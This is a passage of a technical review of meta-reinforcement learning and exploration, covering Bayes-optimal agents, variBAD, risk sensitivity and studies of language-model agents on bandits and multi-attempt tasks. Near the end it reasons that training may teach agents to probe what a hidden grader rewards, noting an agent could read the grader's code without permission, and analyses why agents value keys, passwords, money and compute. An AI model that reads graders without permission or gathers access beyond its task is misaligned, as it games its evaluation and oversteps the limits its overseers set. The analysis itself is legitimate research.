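The decoder is needed only in training. It has to predict steps that the encoder has not yet seen, so the belief must include what the history implies about places the agent hasn't visited. The training objective is

average over tasks of [ J + λ Σ ELBO_t ]

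where J is the expected return, λ sets the weight of the second term, and the sum runs over the steps of the trial. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a standard substitute for a probability that is too hard to calculate:

ELBO_t = E[log p(whole trial | m)] − KL(belief at step t ‖ belief at step t − 1)

The first part of the encoder's training objective is higher when the belief allows accurate predictions. The second part penalizes changes in the belief, so the encoder should revise it only as much as the improvement in predictions justifies.

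Unlike DREAM, variBAD does not need labels that identify the training tasks. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder only to predict, not to raise the agent's reward. The belief may therefore include details that don't help the agent earn reward, such as the wallpaper in the earlier bandit example, if they help the decoder predict what the agent will see.

The main test against a known optimum was a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. The agent started in one corner and received a reward of −0.1 for each step that ended off the goal and 1 for each step that ended on it. After every 15 steps it returned to the corner, but the goal did not move. An extended version of the paper, *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021), specifies that the agent trained to maximize its reward over four such episodes, or 60 steps.

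The goal could be anywhere except around the starting cell. If this rules out the corner and the three cells touching it, 21 cells remain, and the best strategy can be worked out by hand. In the first episode, the agent can check 14 of these cells, one on every step after the first, and leave the other seven along a single shortest path to the opposite corner. If it hasn't found the goal, it follows that path in the second episode and reaches the goal as soon as an agent that knew the goal's location would. Without discounting, this search earns an average of 4.0 in the first episode, compared with about 11.1 for an agent that knows the location, and the two earn the same from the second episode on.

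Zintgraf and colleagues found the same pattern. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the agent that was told the goal from the second episode, variBAD matched it from the third, and posterior sampling did so only after six episodes. Posterior sampling guesses one goal at a time and heads straight for it, even if a different route would check more cells, and it often revisits cells it has already ruled out.

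VariBAD's belief was close to the correct one, but it generally gave unvisited cells slightly too high a probability of containing the goal. As the agent searched, it correctly ruled out the cells it had visited, and once it found the goal, its uncertainty fell almost to zero.

Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for larger tasks, but it can't earn more reward on average than an agent that is told which task it faces. In simulated running tasks, where the direction, speed or the runner's body varied, Zintgraf and colleagues found that variBAD earned almost as much as such an agent within its first episode. The Bayes-optimal agent's average reward must lie between theirs, so variBAD's was at least as close to optimal. But these tasks give frequent rewards, and an agent can tell which way to run after a few steps, so they are a weak test of whether it will accept a substantial loss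 to gain information.

### Exact updates with learned features

More recent work has tried to remove the approximation in variBAD's belief. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) argues that training with the ELBO often produces beliefs that fail to distinguish between tasks, which particularly harms a policy that depends on them.

GLiBRL uses a neural network to turn each state and action into a list of features. It models the next state and the reward as weighted sums of these features plus random noise. Tasks share the same features and differ only in their weights and noise. With a suitable prior, Bayes' rule has an exact solution for this model, so the agent can update its belief with a short calculation and no further training.

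For example, suppose there is one feature, which always equals 1. Its unknown weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the noise is known to have variance 1. A reward of 3 moves the mean to 1.5 and reduces the variance to 1/2. A reward of 0 then moves the mean to 1 and reduces the variance to 1/3. The agent would reach the same final belief if the two rewards came in the opposite order. Mikulik and colleagues' networks seem not to have fully learned to ignore the order of observations. GLiBRL ignores it by design, and also estimates the noise variance.

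You and Kurniawati report that GLiBRL had the highest overall score among nine methods, including variBAD and Duan and colleagues' design, on unseen tasks in two standard sets of simulated robot problems. The optimal score on these problems is unknown, so the comparison doesn't measure how close GLiBRL is to optimal. GLiBRL's belief updates are exact only within its learned model, which can be wrong if the features miss something about a new task. Its policy also receives only the means of the belief, while variBAD's receives the variances too. Two beliefs with the same mean can call for different amounts of exploration, so this could matter in tasks where gathering information means giving up a lot of reward.

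### Tasks that depend on choosing a good probe

Agents receive evidence in the prediction tasks regardless of what they do, and a systematic search is enough in the grid. Other experiments have tested whether agents can choose informative actions when the hidden part of the task is a set of rules.

If two quantities always rise and fall together, watching them can't show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Setting one by hand and seeing whether the other follows is much more informative. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) gave recurrent agents a few steps to investigate a small system of linked variables, then asked a question that depended on the causes. The agents learned to choose informative interventions. But they earned reward only for the final answer, so their only constraint was the number of steps,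 and they never had to give up reward for information.

The Alchemy benchmark, which a DeepMind group introduced in 2021, was much harder for the agents of its time. The agent uses potions to change the properties of stones and gets more reward for some stones than for others. The potions' rules change with every task but follow a common structure, so a few well-chosen experiments can reveal most of them. An ideal Bayesian player runs these experiments and then uses the rules for the rest of the task. The trained agents did not discover the structure and scored far below the ideal player, about as well as a simple strategy that used potions at random. The memory-based agents that did well on small bandits therefore did not automatically learn to experiment when the rules were more complex.

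In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) had better results with a larger memory network and a vast range of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. It improved over repeated attempts at unfamiliar tasks, and on some it improved about as quickly as human players. Hoppmann and Scholz present AdA as the outcome of work that began with gradient-based and recurrent methods. They say its key techniques include an automated curriculum, which adjusts the choice of training tasks as the agent improves, and distillation, in which one network learns from another.

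AdA shows that memory-based training can work on a much wider range of tasks than bandits, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent is Bayes-optimal. Nobody knows the optimal score in AdA's world, and comparing the agent with human players doesn't show how close it comes to that score. Norman and Clune also doubt whether exploring in AdA's tasks requires giving up reward, and that doubt remains unresolved.

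### What happens outside the training distribution

All of these comparisons used new tasks from the training distribution. A network that is Bayes-optimal for one distribution may do badly on another, and this can happen in two ways.

The prior a network learns in training may be wrong for a new task. Suppose a network trained on coins that land heads one time in six on average now faces a fair coin. After ten heads in 20 tosses, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training coins still puts the chance of heads at 11/26, or 0.42. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, its estimate rises to 0.48. A network that matched this predictor exactly would make the same error and gradually correct it.

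The network may also depart from Bayes' rule when it updates on results that were rare in training. Among those training coins, only about one episode in 200 contains 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, so the network gets little practice with such results. Zintgraf and colleagues expected both kinds of error in variBAD, and added that its policy may act poorly on beliefs that did not arise in training. They suggested that poor predictions from the decoder could signal that the agent is outside its training distribution and needs further training.

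A wrong prior does more lasting damage when the agent has to probe to get evidence. A caterpillar trained where only 2% of bushes have food stays on its weed. In a region where 10% have food, it loses 180 on average by staying, and it never discovers the mistake because it never inspects a bush. The opposite error leads to a smaller loss, only about 20 on average, when a caterpillar that learned to inspect bushes where 10% have food is in a region where 2% do. Each caterpillar that makes the trip also learns what is in its bush.

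Agents trained on an unrepresentative set of tasks may explore too little or too much on other tasks, even if training worked perfectly. A close match to the Bayes-optimal agent in training doesn't show which will happen.

### Risk and ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent also has attitudes to uncertainty that a designer may not want. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) distinguish risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it does not. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral to both because it considers only the average return and treats its prior as if it were known to be correct.

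They illustrate this with urns of ten marbles. Green marbles give 1, red marbles give −1 and white marbles give nothing. The agent can draw from an urn of white marbles, which always gives 0, or from another urn:

| Agent | Other urn has 5 green and 5 red | Other urn has 10 blue, reward unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse | White urn | White urn |
| Ambiguity-averse | Indifferent | White urn |

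In the table, the Bayes-optimal and risk-averse agents are assumed to consider −1, 0 and 1 equally likely values for a blue marble. The ambiguity-averse agent considers several priors and judges each urn by the least favorable one.

Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with people showed in 1961 that a single pessimistic prior can't explain ambiguity aversion. Someone who avoids an urn of unknown contents because they suspect it has too few green marbles should prefer that urn when red marbles win the prize instead, but people tend to keep avoiding it.

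Grau-Moya and colleagues produced risk-sensitive agents by changing the training data. In ordinary training, results follow their true probabilities. Here the program multiplied the probability of each result by exp(βV), where V is the agent's own estimate of how good that result is, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. A negative β makes bad results more common in training than they really are, so the agent learns to avoid options whose results vary widely. For small β, the value it learns for an option is approximately

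average reward + β × variance of the reward

With β = −1, an urn with eight green marbles and two red ones would give green only about 35% of the time in training, so its average would be about −0.3 instead of the true 0.6. The agent should therefore prefer the white urn unless the other has at least nine green marbles. In the experiments, agents trained with β = −1 did choose the certain option most of the time, and higher values of β made them take more risks. With β = 0, which is ordinary training, they were nearly neutral. The researchers suggest that the training algorithm caused this small departure from the optimum.

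They also tested agents that could not see the urns' contents and had to learn them by drawing marbles over 20 steps. In training, all the marbles in one urn were the same color, so a single draw revealed its contents. Agents with β of 0 or below always drew from that urn first. Even a risk-averse agent can therefore learn to gather information, at least when the informative draw is also the safer choice.

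An ambiguity-sensitive agent needs a way to recognize unfamiliar situations. Grau-Moya and colleagues separately trained 20 agents on urns of red, green and white marbles. The agents' estimates were similar for familiar urns but differed for urns with colors absent from their training, and the differences grew with the number of unfamiliar marbles. Another agent, the top-level policy, was then trained on urns that also contained blue marbles, which were new to the first 20. It received only the mean and spread of the 20 agents' estimates.

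The test used yellow marbles, which none of the agents had seen. The top-level policy avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had given a negative reward, and sought those urns out if blue had given a positive one. The same happened in a small grid with 20 scattered marbles, some an unfamiliar gray. Agents that had learned to avoid ambiguity picked up fewer gray marbles, and also slightly fewer of the green ones they knew to be good, because the marbles they were avoiding blocked their path.

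The top-level policy had no information about whether yellow or gray marbles were worth having. It applied what it had learned about one unfamiliar thing to all the others, so its caution was appropriate only if new things in its later environment tended to be bad. Avoiding unfamiliar things reduces risk for an agent with a hidden task, but it also prevents the agent from learning what a yellow marble is worth, which it could find out by drawing one.

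## Do language-model agents learn to gather information?

A language-model agent resembles the memory-based agents described earlier. Its memory is its context window, the text it can read at each step. It also has what it learned in pretraining, which may include descriptions of slot machines and good ways to play them. Researchers first tested whether such models explore without further training, and later trained them across many tasks to see whether they could learn to explore.

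### Early tests on bandits

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem described in words. One of five buttons gave a reward with probability 0.6, and the others each did so with probability 0.4. The model usually had 100 presses, and its prompt contained the results so far. The researchers tried many versions of the prompt. In some, they hinted that the model should balance exploring and exploiting, replaced the list of results with each button's average, or let the model reason in writing before it chose.

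Most versions failed because the model settled on one button after a few early presses, and if that was a poor one, it never went back to the best. GPT-4 with the plainest prompt did this in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 presses. In five of ten runs of 100 presses, it never pressed the best button in the second half. A greedy rule that always takes the button with the best average did the same in 48% of runs, and Thompson sampling (posterior sampling applied to bandits) did so in 1%. Two versions in which GPT-4 gave a probability for each button had the opposite fault and kept pressing all five about equally often.

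Only GPT-4 with the hint, the averages and written reasoning avoided both faults. Over 200 presses, it neglected the best button in 3% of 40 runs, compared with 12% when it saw the raw list of results instead of the averages. The averages therefore contributed to its success, but in a more complex task the designer may not know what summary to provide.

None of this directly measures how far the models are from a Bayes-optimal agent, which also sometimes abandons the best button. In the 200-press runs, the version with the raw list even had the higher median reward, 0.65 compared with 0.54, on a scale where always pressing a poor button averages 0 and always pressing the best one averages 1. But the median doesn't reflect the minority of runs that get stuck, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered reward too noisy in experiments this small to separate good methods from bad. Over 500 presses,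 GPT-4 with the plainest prompt clearly earned much less than the standard algorithms.

### Greedy choices

A year later, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. In bandits with ten arms and 50 pulls, when the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the arms and the larger two tried 65%, nearly all of them within the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action had earned low rewards. The largest mostly didn't do this, but it still favored the best arm it had already tried.

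In another test, the researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to follow a standard bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest. In a common version the score is

average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. After 30 pulls, an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 20 of them scores 1.08, and an arm that has averaged 0.3 over the other 10 scores 1.12, so UCB pulls the arm that looks worse. An arm that nobody has tried always comes first.

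The model correctly identified the arm with the highest score 87% of the time. When it did, it pulled that arm in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% in the paper's introduction) it pulled the best of the arms it had already tried. When a program tried every arm once before the model took over, the same model nearly matched UCB. Its weakness was therefore mainly in gathering information, since it used what it had well.

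Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models by reinforcement learning on many bandits. The 2-billion-parameter model tried a smaller share of the arms after 10,000 updates than at the start, but after 30,000 the share was 12 percentage points higher than at the start. The early dip fits Norman and Clune's account of how training can discourage exploration. Giving the model a bonus of 1 each time it tried a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and reduced the loss of reward. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this one is never taken back, so it can also reward an agent for trying too many arms. Training the model to copy UCB's choices brought it close to UCB's performance, as copying the Gittins strategy did for Duan and colleagues' network.

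Trying few arms can be reasonable. With 20 arms and only 50 pulls, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, which uses its first 20 pulls to try each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon. With so few pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent might also leave some arms untried.

### Learning to ask useful questions

A model that learns to gather information in one kind of task may also do so in others. To test this, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of text tasks in which the agent has to discover something hidden, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a customer-service case about a faulty product. In twenty questions, the secret word is the hidden part of the task, and each question is a probe for it.

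The PAPRIKA training method has a model generate about 20 attempts at each task. It pairs the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a worse one chosen at random, then trains the model to make the better attempt more likely. Wasteful questions therefore count against an attempt, although the program never scores individual questions. After training on about 22,500 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 47% more often than before, averaged over the ten task groups, and usually needed fewer turns.

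In the most informative test, Tajwar and colleagues left one group of tasks out of training and measured the model's success on it. Training on the other nine groups raised success on bandits from 42.25% to 62.25% but made almost no difference on Mastermind, the code-breaking game. They do not expect the skill to transfer to every new kind of task, and they note that the method needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

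The bandit in this test was also easier than the usual one because the agent pulled arms for 20 turns and was then scored only on whether it could name the best arm. The test shows that the model learned to choose more informative pulls, but not that it learned when to give up reward for information.

### Training across several attempts

A method called LaMer comes closer to the meta-RL of the earlier sections. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on trials of up to three episodes. If an episode fails, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. It then starts again from the same position, with its earlier episodes and reflections in its context. The trial ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of episodes.

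The return for an action in episode n adds the later episodes to the current one:

G = g_n + γ_traj × g_(n+1) + γ_traj² × g_(n+2) + …

Here g_n is the reward still to come in the current episode, the other g terms are the returns of later episodes, and γ_traj is the discount factor between episodes, normally 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for a success, the trial is worth 1 for a success on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. A failed first attempt can therefore receive credit if it makes a later success more likely. The training program also scores each reflection by the next episode's reward, so the agent learns what is worth writing down.

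The researchers compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained on single episodes with the same optimizer, GiGPO. Both methods learned from the same number of attempts at each update. The researchers tested them in three environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; MineSweeper, where the player must clear a grid without clicking on a hidden mine; and Webshop, a simulated online store where the agent must find a product that fits a request.

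| Environment and training | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer did better than ordinary training after three attempts in every environment, but its first attempts were worse on MineSweeper and Webshop. One would expect this if the agent gives up some success on its first attempt in order to learn about the board or the store. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the later attempts count. With the rewards just described and γ_traj = 0.6, LaMer's results on MineSweeper are worth 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training.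 The two would be equal at γ_traj ≈ 0.36 on MineSweeper and about 0.33 on Webshop. In these two environments, a user who wants the task done on the first attempt would do better with the ordinary agent.

Probing may be only part of the reason for the lower first-attempt scores. For each task in an update, ordinary training generated 24 separate first attempts, while LaMer generated 8, each followed by up to two more attempts, so LaMer's agent had less practice at succeeding on the first attempt.

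Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with other values of γ_traj. An intermediate value such as 0.6 gave the best results after three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while a larger value such as 0.9 was best on MineSweeper. In theory, a value of 1 would make the agent's return equal its chance of success within three attempts, so the best policy for that value would also score highest on this measure. The better results at 0.6 therefore suggest that training had trouble finding the best policy when later episodes counted for more.

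The trained agents kept some of their advantage on harder tasks. LaMer was ahead by 10 percentage points on Sokoban with the most boxes tested, and by 5 on MineSweeper with the most mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because each attempt in a trial has to wait for the one before it.

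### Using information or guessing again

An agent can succeed on a later attempt by trying something different, without having learned anything. On MineSweeper, LaMer's agent solved 40% of the boards it had failed once on its second attempt. It solved 74.4% of all boards within three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 44.1% chance of success, that figure would be higher, at 82.5%. Boards differ in difficulty, so the ones the agent fails should be harder to solve by guessing again, but the success rates alone can't show how much the agent used what it had seen.

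Comparing different kinds of memory gives better evidence. Agents that kept only their written reflections succeeded on 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% for those that kept only a record of their moves. On Sokoban, the figures were 56.4% and 34.8%. What the agents carried forward evidently mattered, but each type of agent was trained separately, which could also have changed its first attempts. Erasing a trained agent's memory just before its second attempt would be a more direct test.

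Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' attempts were. The untrained model's attempts varied most, the ordinary agent's varied least, and LaMer's were in between. They interpret LaMer's result as a better balance between exploring and exploiting. But variety is a poor measure of information gathering. The untrained model succeeded least despite varying most, and a Bayes-optimal agent with one best probe would make the same first move every time it faced the same board.

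In Sokoban, the player can see the whole board. An agent that fails may learn that its plan was bad, so LaMer's gain there is better evidence of learning from mistakes than of learning to identify a hidden task. MineSweeper and Webshop do hide some information, and LaMer improves on ordinary training in both. But the results include no Bayes-optimal score for three attempts, so they don't show how much further an agent could improve.

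### Opponents with hidden strategies

In a game against another player, the hidden part of the task can be the opponent's strategy. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three-game series, each against a single opponent, without telling it which opponent it faced. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive. An agent could use the early games to learn how its opponent plays and the last game to exploit that.

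MAGE is meant to reward the result of the final episode alone. It does this by rewarding improvement, so that the earlier results cancel:

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

This is the same kind of cancellation as in potential-based shaping, but it is incomplete because MAGE discounts later episodes by a factor of 0.6 when it assigns credit to an action. Winning the first game still has a weight of 0.4 in the credit for an action in that game.

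At tic-tac-toe against a search program, the trained agent succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary training with GiGPO. At Kuhn poker it reached 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical limit. The GiGPO agent also reached 65.6%, so the poker result doesn't show that learning about the opponent helped.

MAGE also started weakly and did well on later attempts in tasks without an opponent. Its success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3% on Sokoban, and from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth on Webshop. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they can't fall with more attempts.

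When Yang and colleagues ran LaMer themselves, it did worse than ordinary GiGPO on Webshop (70.3% compared with 79.7%) and on Sokoban (68.8% compared with 71.9%), the reverse of LaMer's original results. One difference is that their agents, unlike LaMer's original ones, reasoned in writing before acting. Training across episodes can help, but the size and even the direction of its effect seem to depend on the setup.

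### When information has a price

The agents in these tests had to fail an attempt or use a turn to get information. Other studies explicitly penalize each probe. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize of 1. The agent can guess immediately or check boxes first, and each check multiplies its final reward by γ.

Suppose the boxes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Guessing immediately is worth 0.5. If γ = 0.9, the agent should check the most likely box and, if it is empty, check the next one. This plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. If γ = 0.4, the best plan that starts with a check is worth only 0.32, so the agent should guess immediately.

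Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' optimal policy in 23% of 100 games when the prompt left out the probabilities, and in 94% when it gave them. The low score is partly due to the missing probabilities. A small model can judge whether a probe is worthwhile if it has the relevant numbers and can reason in writing. When Qwen3-8B had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing, it matched the policy only 20% of the time.

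Ding and colleagues describe the optimal policy as guessing if the most likely box has a probability above γ and checking otherwise. This rule is correct for two boxes but can be slightly suboptimal for three. With the probabilities above and γ = 0.6, following the rule means checking, which is worth at most 0.48, while guessing is worth 0.5.

Realistic tasks seldom come with probabilities. In a quiz, the same model could answer from memory or pay to look something up, and searching was worthwhile if

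γ × (chance of being right after searching) > (chance of being right from memory)

The model's stated confidence in its own memory differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A simple statistical correction reduced the gap to 3 points. When the prompt included the corrected confidence, the model's choices depended more on the price, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

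A programming task tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the same judgment. The agent had to load a data file whose format it could not see, but the file's name gave a clue. It could test one feature of the format at a time or just run its code. Each test or run reduced the reward, and the researchers varied the reduction for runs. For example, if a test kept 81% of the reward, a run kept between 90% and 43%. The trained agent tested first on every task, even when a run reduced the reward only slightly. Giving it explicit probabilities during training made it adapt to the size of the reduction and raised its average reward from 0.259 to 0.268. Always testing first was therefore not the best policy, but it lost fairly little reward.

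Larger models also misjudge when to look things up. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe people, places and other entities that had come up in real chats. Each model answered without a web search, with a compulsory one, and with the choice left to it. The researchers then worked out the score each model would have had if it had searched only when searching improved its answer:

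| Model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-OSS-120B searched too rarely, Mistral never searched, and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions, so it did no better than if it had never searched. Forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search worsened its answers to 32% of the questions it already answered well. When the number of searches was limited, the models used them poorly and often exceeded the limit.

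The hindsight score is not a fair target, though, because it depends on results that no agent could know before searching. Luck also inflates it. If two answers to a question were each right 85% of the time and searching made no difference, picking the better one afterward would be right up to 98% of the time. A Bayes-optimal agent would score below the hindsight score, so the gap of 0.09 for GPT-5.5 is an upper limit on what better choices could gain.

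Estimating the value of information requires predicting both whether a model needs help and whether a search would provide it. Wu and colleagues predicted the need more successfully than the benefit. A small classifier that used the model's internal state was usually a better guide to the need than the model's own statement. The benefit is harder to predict because it also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses the results.

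### Does ordinary post-training amount to meta-RL?

Post-training is the training a language model receives after learning to predict text. It can include reinforcement learning in many environments, such as programming projects and web searches, where a grader scores the result. If the agent can't see the grader's rules, part of its task is hidden, much as in meta-RL.

The argument for the resemblance is the earlier one about average return, which applies because the same weights are used in all the environments. Suppose that a programming task doesn't specify a date format. The grader accepts one format in 70% of training tasks and another in the remaining 30%, and an example file in the project shows which. If looking at the file reduces the reward by 5%, an agent that looks earns 0.95 on average and one that guesses the more common format earns 0.7. Training that maximizes average reward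 should therefore favor looking, even if its designers don't know about meta-RL. The agent looks at the file and uses what it learns in the same episode, so it doesn't need to carry anything over between attempts.

But the resemblance is incomplete, as LaMer's comparison makes clear:

| | LaMer | Ordinary RL on single episodes |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent keeps after a failed attempt | Its moves and its reflection | Nothing |
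| Rewards that can credit an early probe | This attempt and later ones | This attempt only |
| When the agent can use the result of an attempt | On the next attempt | Never |

The last row matters most for an unseen grader. The networks in earlier sections received each reward as an input, but a language-model agent may get its score only after the episode ends. The score then changes the agent's weights, but the agent can't use it on the current task. It has to learn about the grader from other evidence, such as instructions, example files or error messages. If the instructions already specify everything the grader checks, the agent has nothing to find out and the problem is ordinary multi-task learning.

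The training algorithm may also fail to maximize average reward. Ding and colleagues used GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same task and, in its original form, divides the differences by their spread. Suppose half the attempts in the date example look at the file and half guess the common format. Guessing earns 0.05 more on 70% of tasks, and looking earns 0.95 more on the other 30%. Dividing by the spread makes these differences equal, so training pushes the agent toward guessing on 70% of tasks and equally hard toward looking on only 30%. The agent could then learn to guess, although looking earns more on average.

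Ding and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent on a programming task with a hidden part. The agent learned to probe, but it tested first out of habit instead of adjusting to the penalty for testing as a Bayes-optimal agent would. In the LaMer paper, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained at most 3.1 percentage points from two further attempts. Both results come from small models trained on one kind of task at a time. Tajwar and colleagues' transfer results suggest that broader training might produce more flexible behavior.

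These studies document research setups. The claim that post-training teaches commercial models to investigate what an unseen grader rewards is an inference from the form of the training objective. The inference is strongest for long tasks with incomplete instructions, where the agent can find the missing information before anyone scores its work. In the date example, that information was in a file the agent was allowed to read. Reading the grader's code would have answered the question just as well, whether or not the agent had permission to open it.

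## When is gaining access or resources part of the best way to learn?

An agent gains access when it becomes able to observe or act on something previously closed to it. Access may provide only information, as when an agent opens a grader's code and learns about its task. It may also provide resources, as when an agent finds the key to a storeroom and can both look inside and take what is there. A Bayes-optimal agent values access by how much it raises the expected return. How long access stays useful, and how much the agent should give up for it, depend on whether that increase comes from information, resources, or both.

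### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a hyperstate into two parts. If s is the physical state, h is the history so far, and h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything, then

V(s, h) = V_O(s) + V_I(s, h)

V_O(s) = V(s, h₀)

V_I(s, h) = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

V_O is the value of opportunity, the best expected return from the agent's current position if it had learned nothing yet. It is higher near a known goal and lower near the edge of an icy cliff. V_I is the value of information, the amount that the agent's knowledge adds to or subtracts from that return.

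For the caterpillar, which can eat at its weed or inspect a bush that has a 10% chance of better food, the two parts are:

| Position and knowledge | Total value | Opportunity | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the weed, nothing learned | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| At the bush, before the first bite | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| At the bush, knowing it has food | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| At the bush, knowing it is empty | 394 | 637 | −243 |
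| Back at the weed, knowing the bush is empty | 420 | 600 | −180 |

We can add to this example either a lookout from which the caterpillar can see what is in the bush, or a locked gate on the path and a key that opens it. The caterpillar gives up some reward at the start in exchange for the lookout or the key, and using either takes no time. Neither addition is in Lidayan and colleagues' paper, so the amounts given up below are new calculations from the paper's rewards, with γ = 0.95.

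Using the lookout changes only the caterpillar's information, while the key raises its opportunity from 420 to 600 before it has learned anything. But the caterpillar wants the key mainly in order to learn. If it couldn't change its plan after the first bite, it would stay at the weed whether or not the gate was open, and the key would be no use to it. The split between information and opportunity separates what the agent knows from what its position allows it to do, but it doesn't show whether the agent will use that position to learn.

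To find that out, one can compare the key's value to an ordinary caterpillar with its value to one that must follow a fixed rule:

| Chance of food in the bush | Value of the key | Value under a fixed rule | Part that depends on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 50% | 1,178 | 1,000 | 178 |
| 100% | 2,425 | 2,425 | 0 |

At 10%, the key is valuable only because it lets the caterpillar inspect the bush and leave. At 50%, most of the key's value comes from the food, and the caterpillar would give up 1,000 for it even if it could learn nothing. At 100%, there is nothing to learn. An agent that seeks access may therefore be gathering information, collecting a reward it already expects, or both, and taking the key looks the same in each case.

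### What a lookout and a key are worth

If the path is open, the lookout is worth up to 62.5, the same as the informant's answer in the earlier example. If the path is locked and there is no key, the lookout is worth nothing, because the caterpillar will stay at the weed whatever it sees. The key alone is worth up to 180, and the key and the lookout together are worth 242.5.

The lookout can be worth much more than 62.5 if the caterpillar has to buy the key, because it can look first and buy the key only if the bush has food:

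| Price of the key | Best return without the lookout | Best return after looking | Value of the lookout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 662.5 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 652.5 | 152.5 |
| 180 | 420 | 644.5 | 224.5 |
| 1,000 | 420 | 562.5 | 142.5 |
| 2,425 | 420 | 420 | 0 |

More information can make an agent seek either less access or more. The lookout is worth most when the key costs 180, the price at which a caterpillar with no further information is undecided about buying it. At lower prices, the caterpillar would buy the key every time without looking, but looking first reduces this to one time in ten. At a price of 1,000, it would never buy the key without looking, but should buy it if it sees food.

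The key is worth only what the caterpillar can expect to gain from the trip, so it is worth nothing once the probability of food falls to the break-even point of about 2.8%. A caterpillar that already owns the key gains nothing by keeping it once it knows the bush is empty.

### Resources that last beyond one task

That changes if the key also opens gates in later tasks. Suppose the caterpillar faces a series of tasks, each with a new weed and a new locked bush that has a 10% chance of food. We treat γ = 0.95 as the chance that a task continues after each step, so that one task ends before the next begins. The expected total reward in each task then equals the discounted return above.

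A key that works in every task is worth 180 per task. If it costs 500, the caterpillar should not buy it for one or two tasks but should buy it for three, when it is worth 540. If the first bush turns out to be empty, a single-use key becomes worthless, but a reusable key keeps its full value for the remaining tasks. But if each task counts only 0.6 as much as the one before, the key is worth at most 180/(1 − 0.6) = 450, so the caterpillar should not pay 500 for it no matter how many tasks are to come.

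An agent has a reason to acquire money, computing time or a general-purpose password before it knows what it will need them for, because they are useful in many tasks. It has less reason to acquire a map of one building, which is useful mainly in that building.

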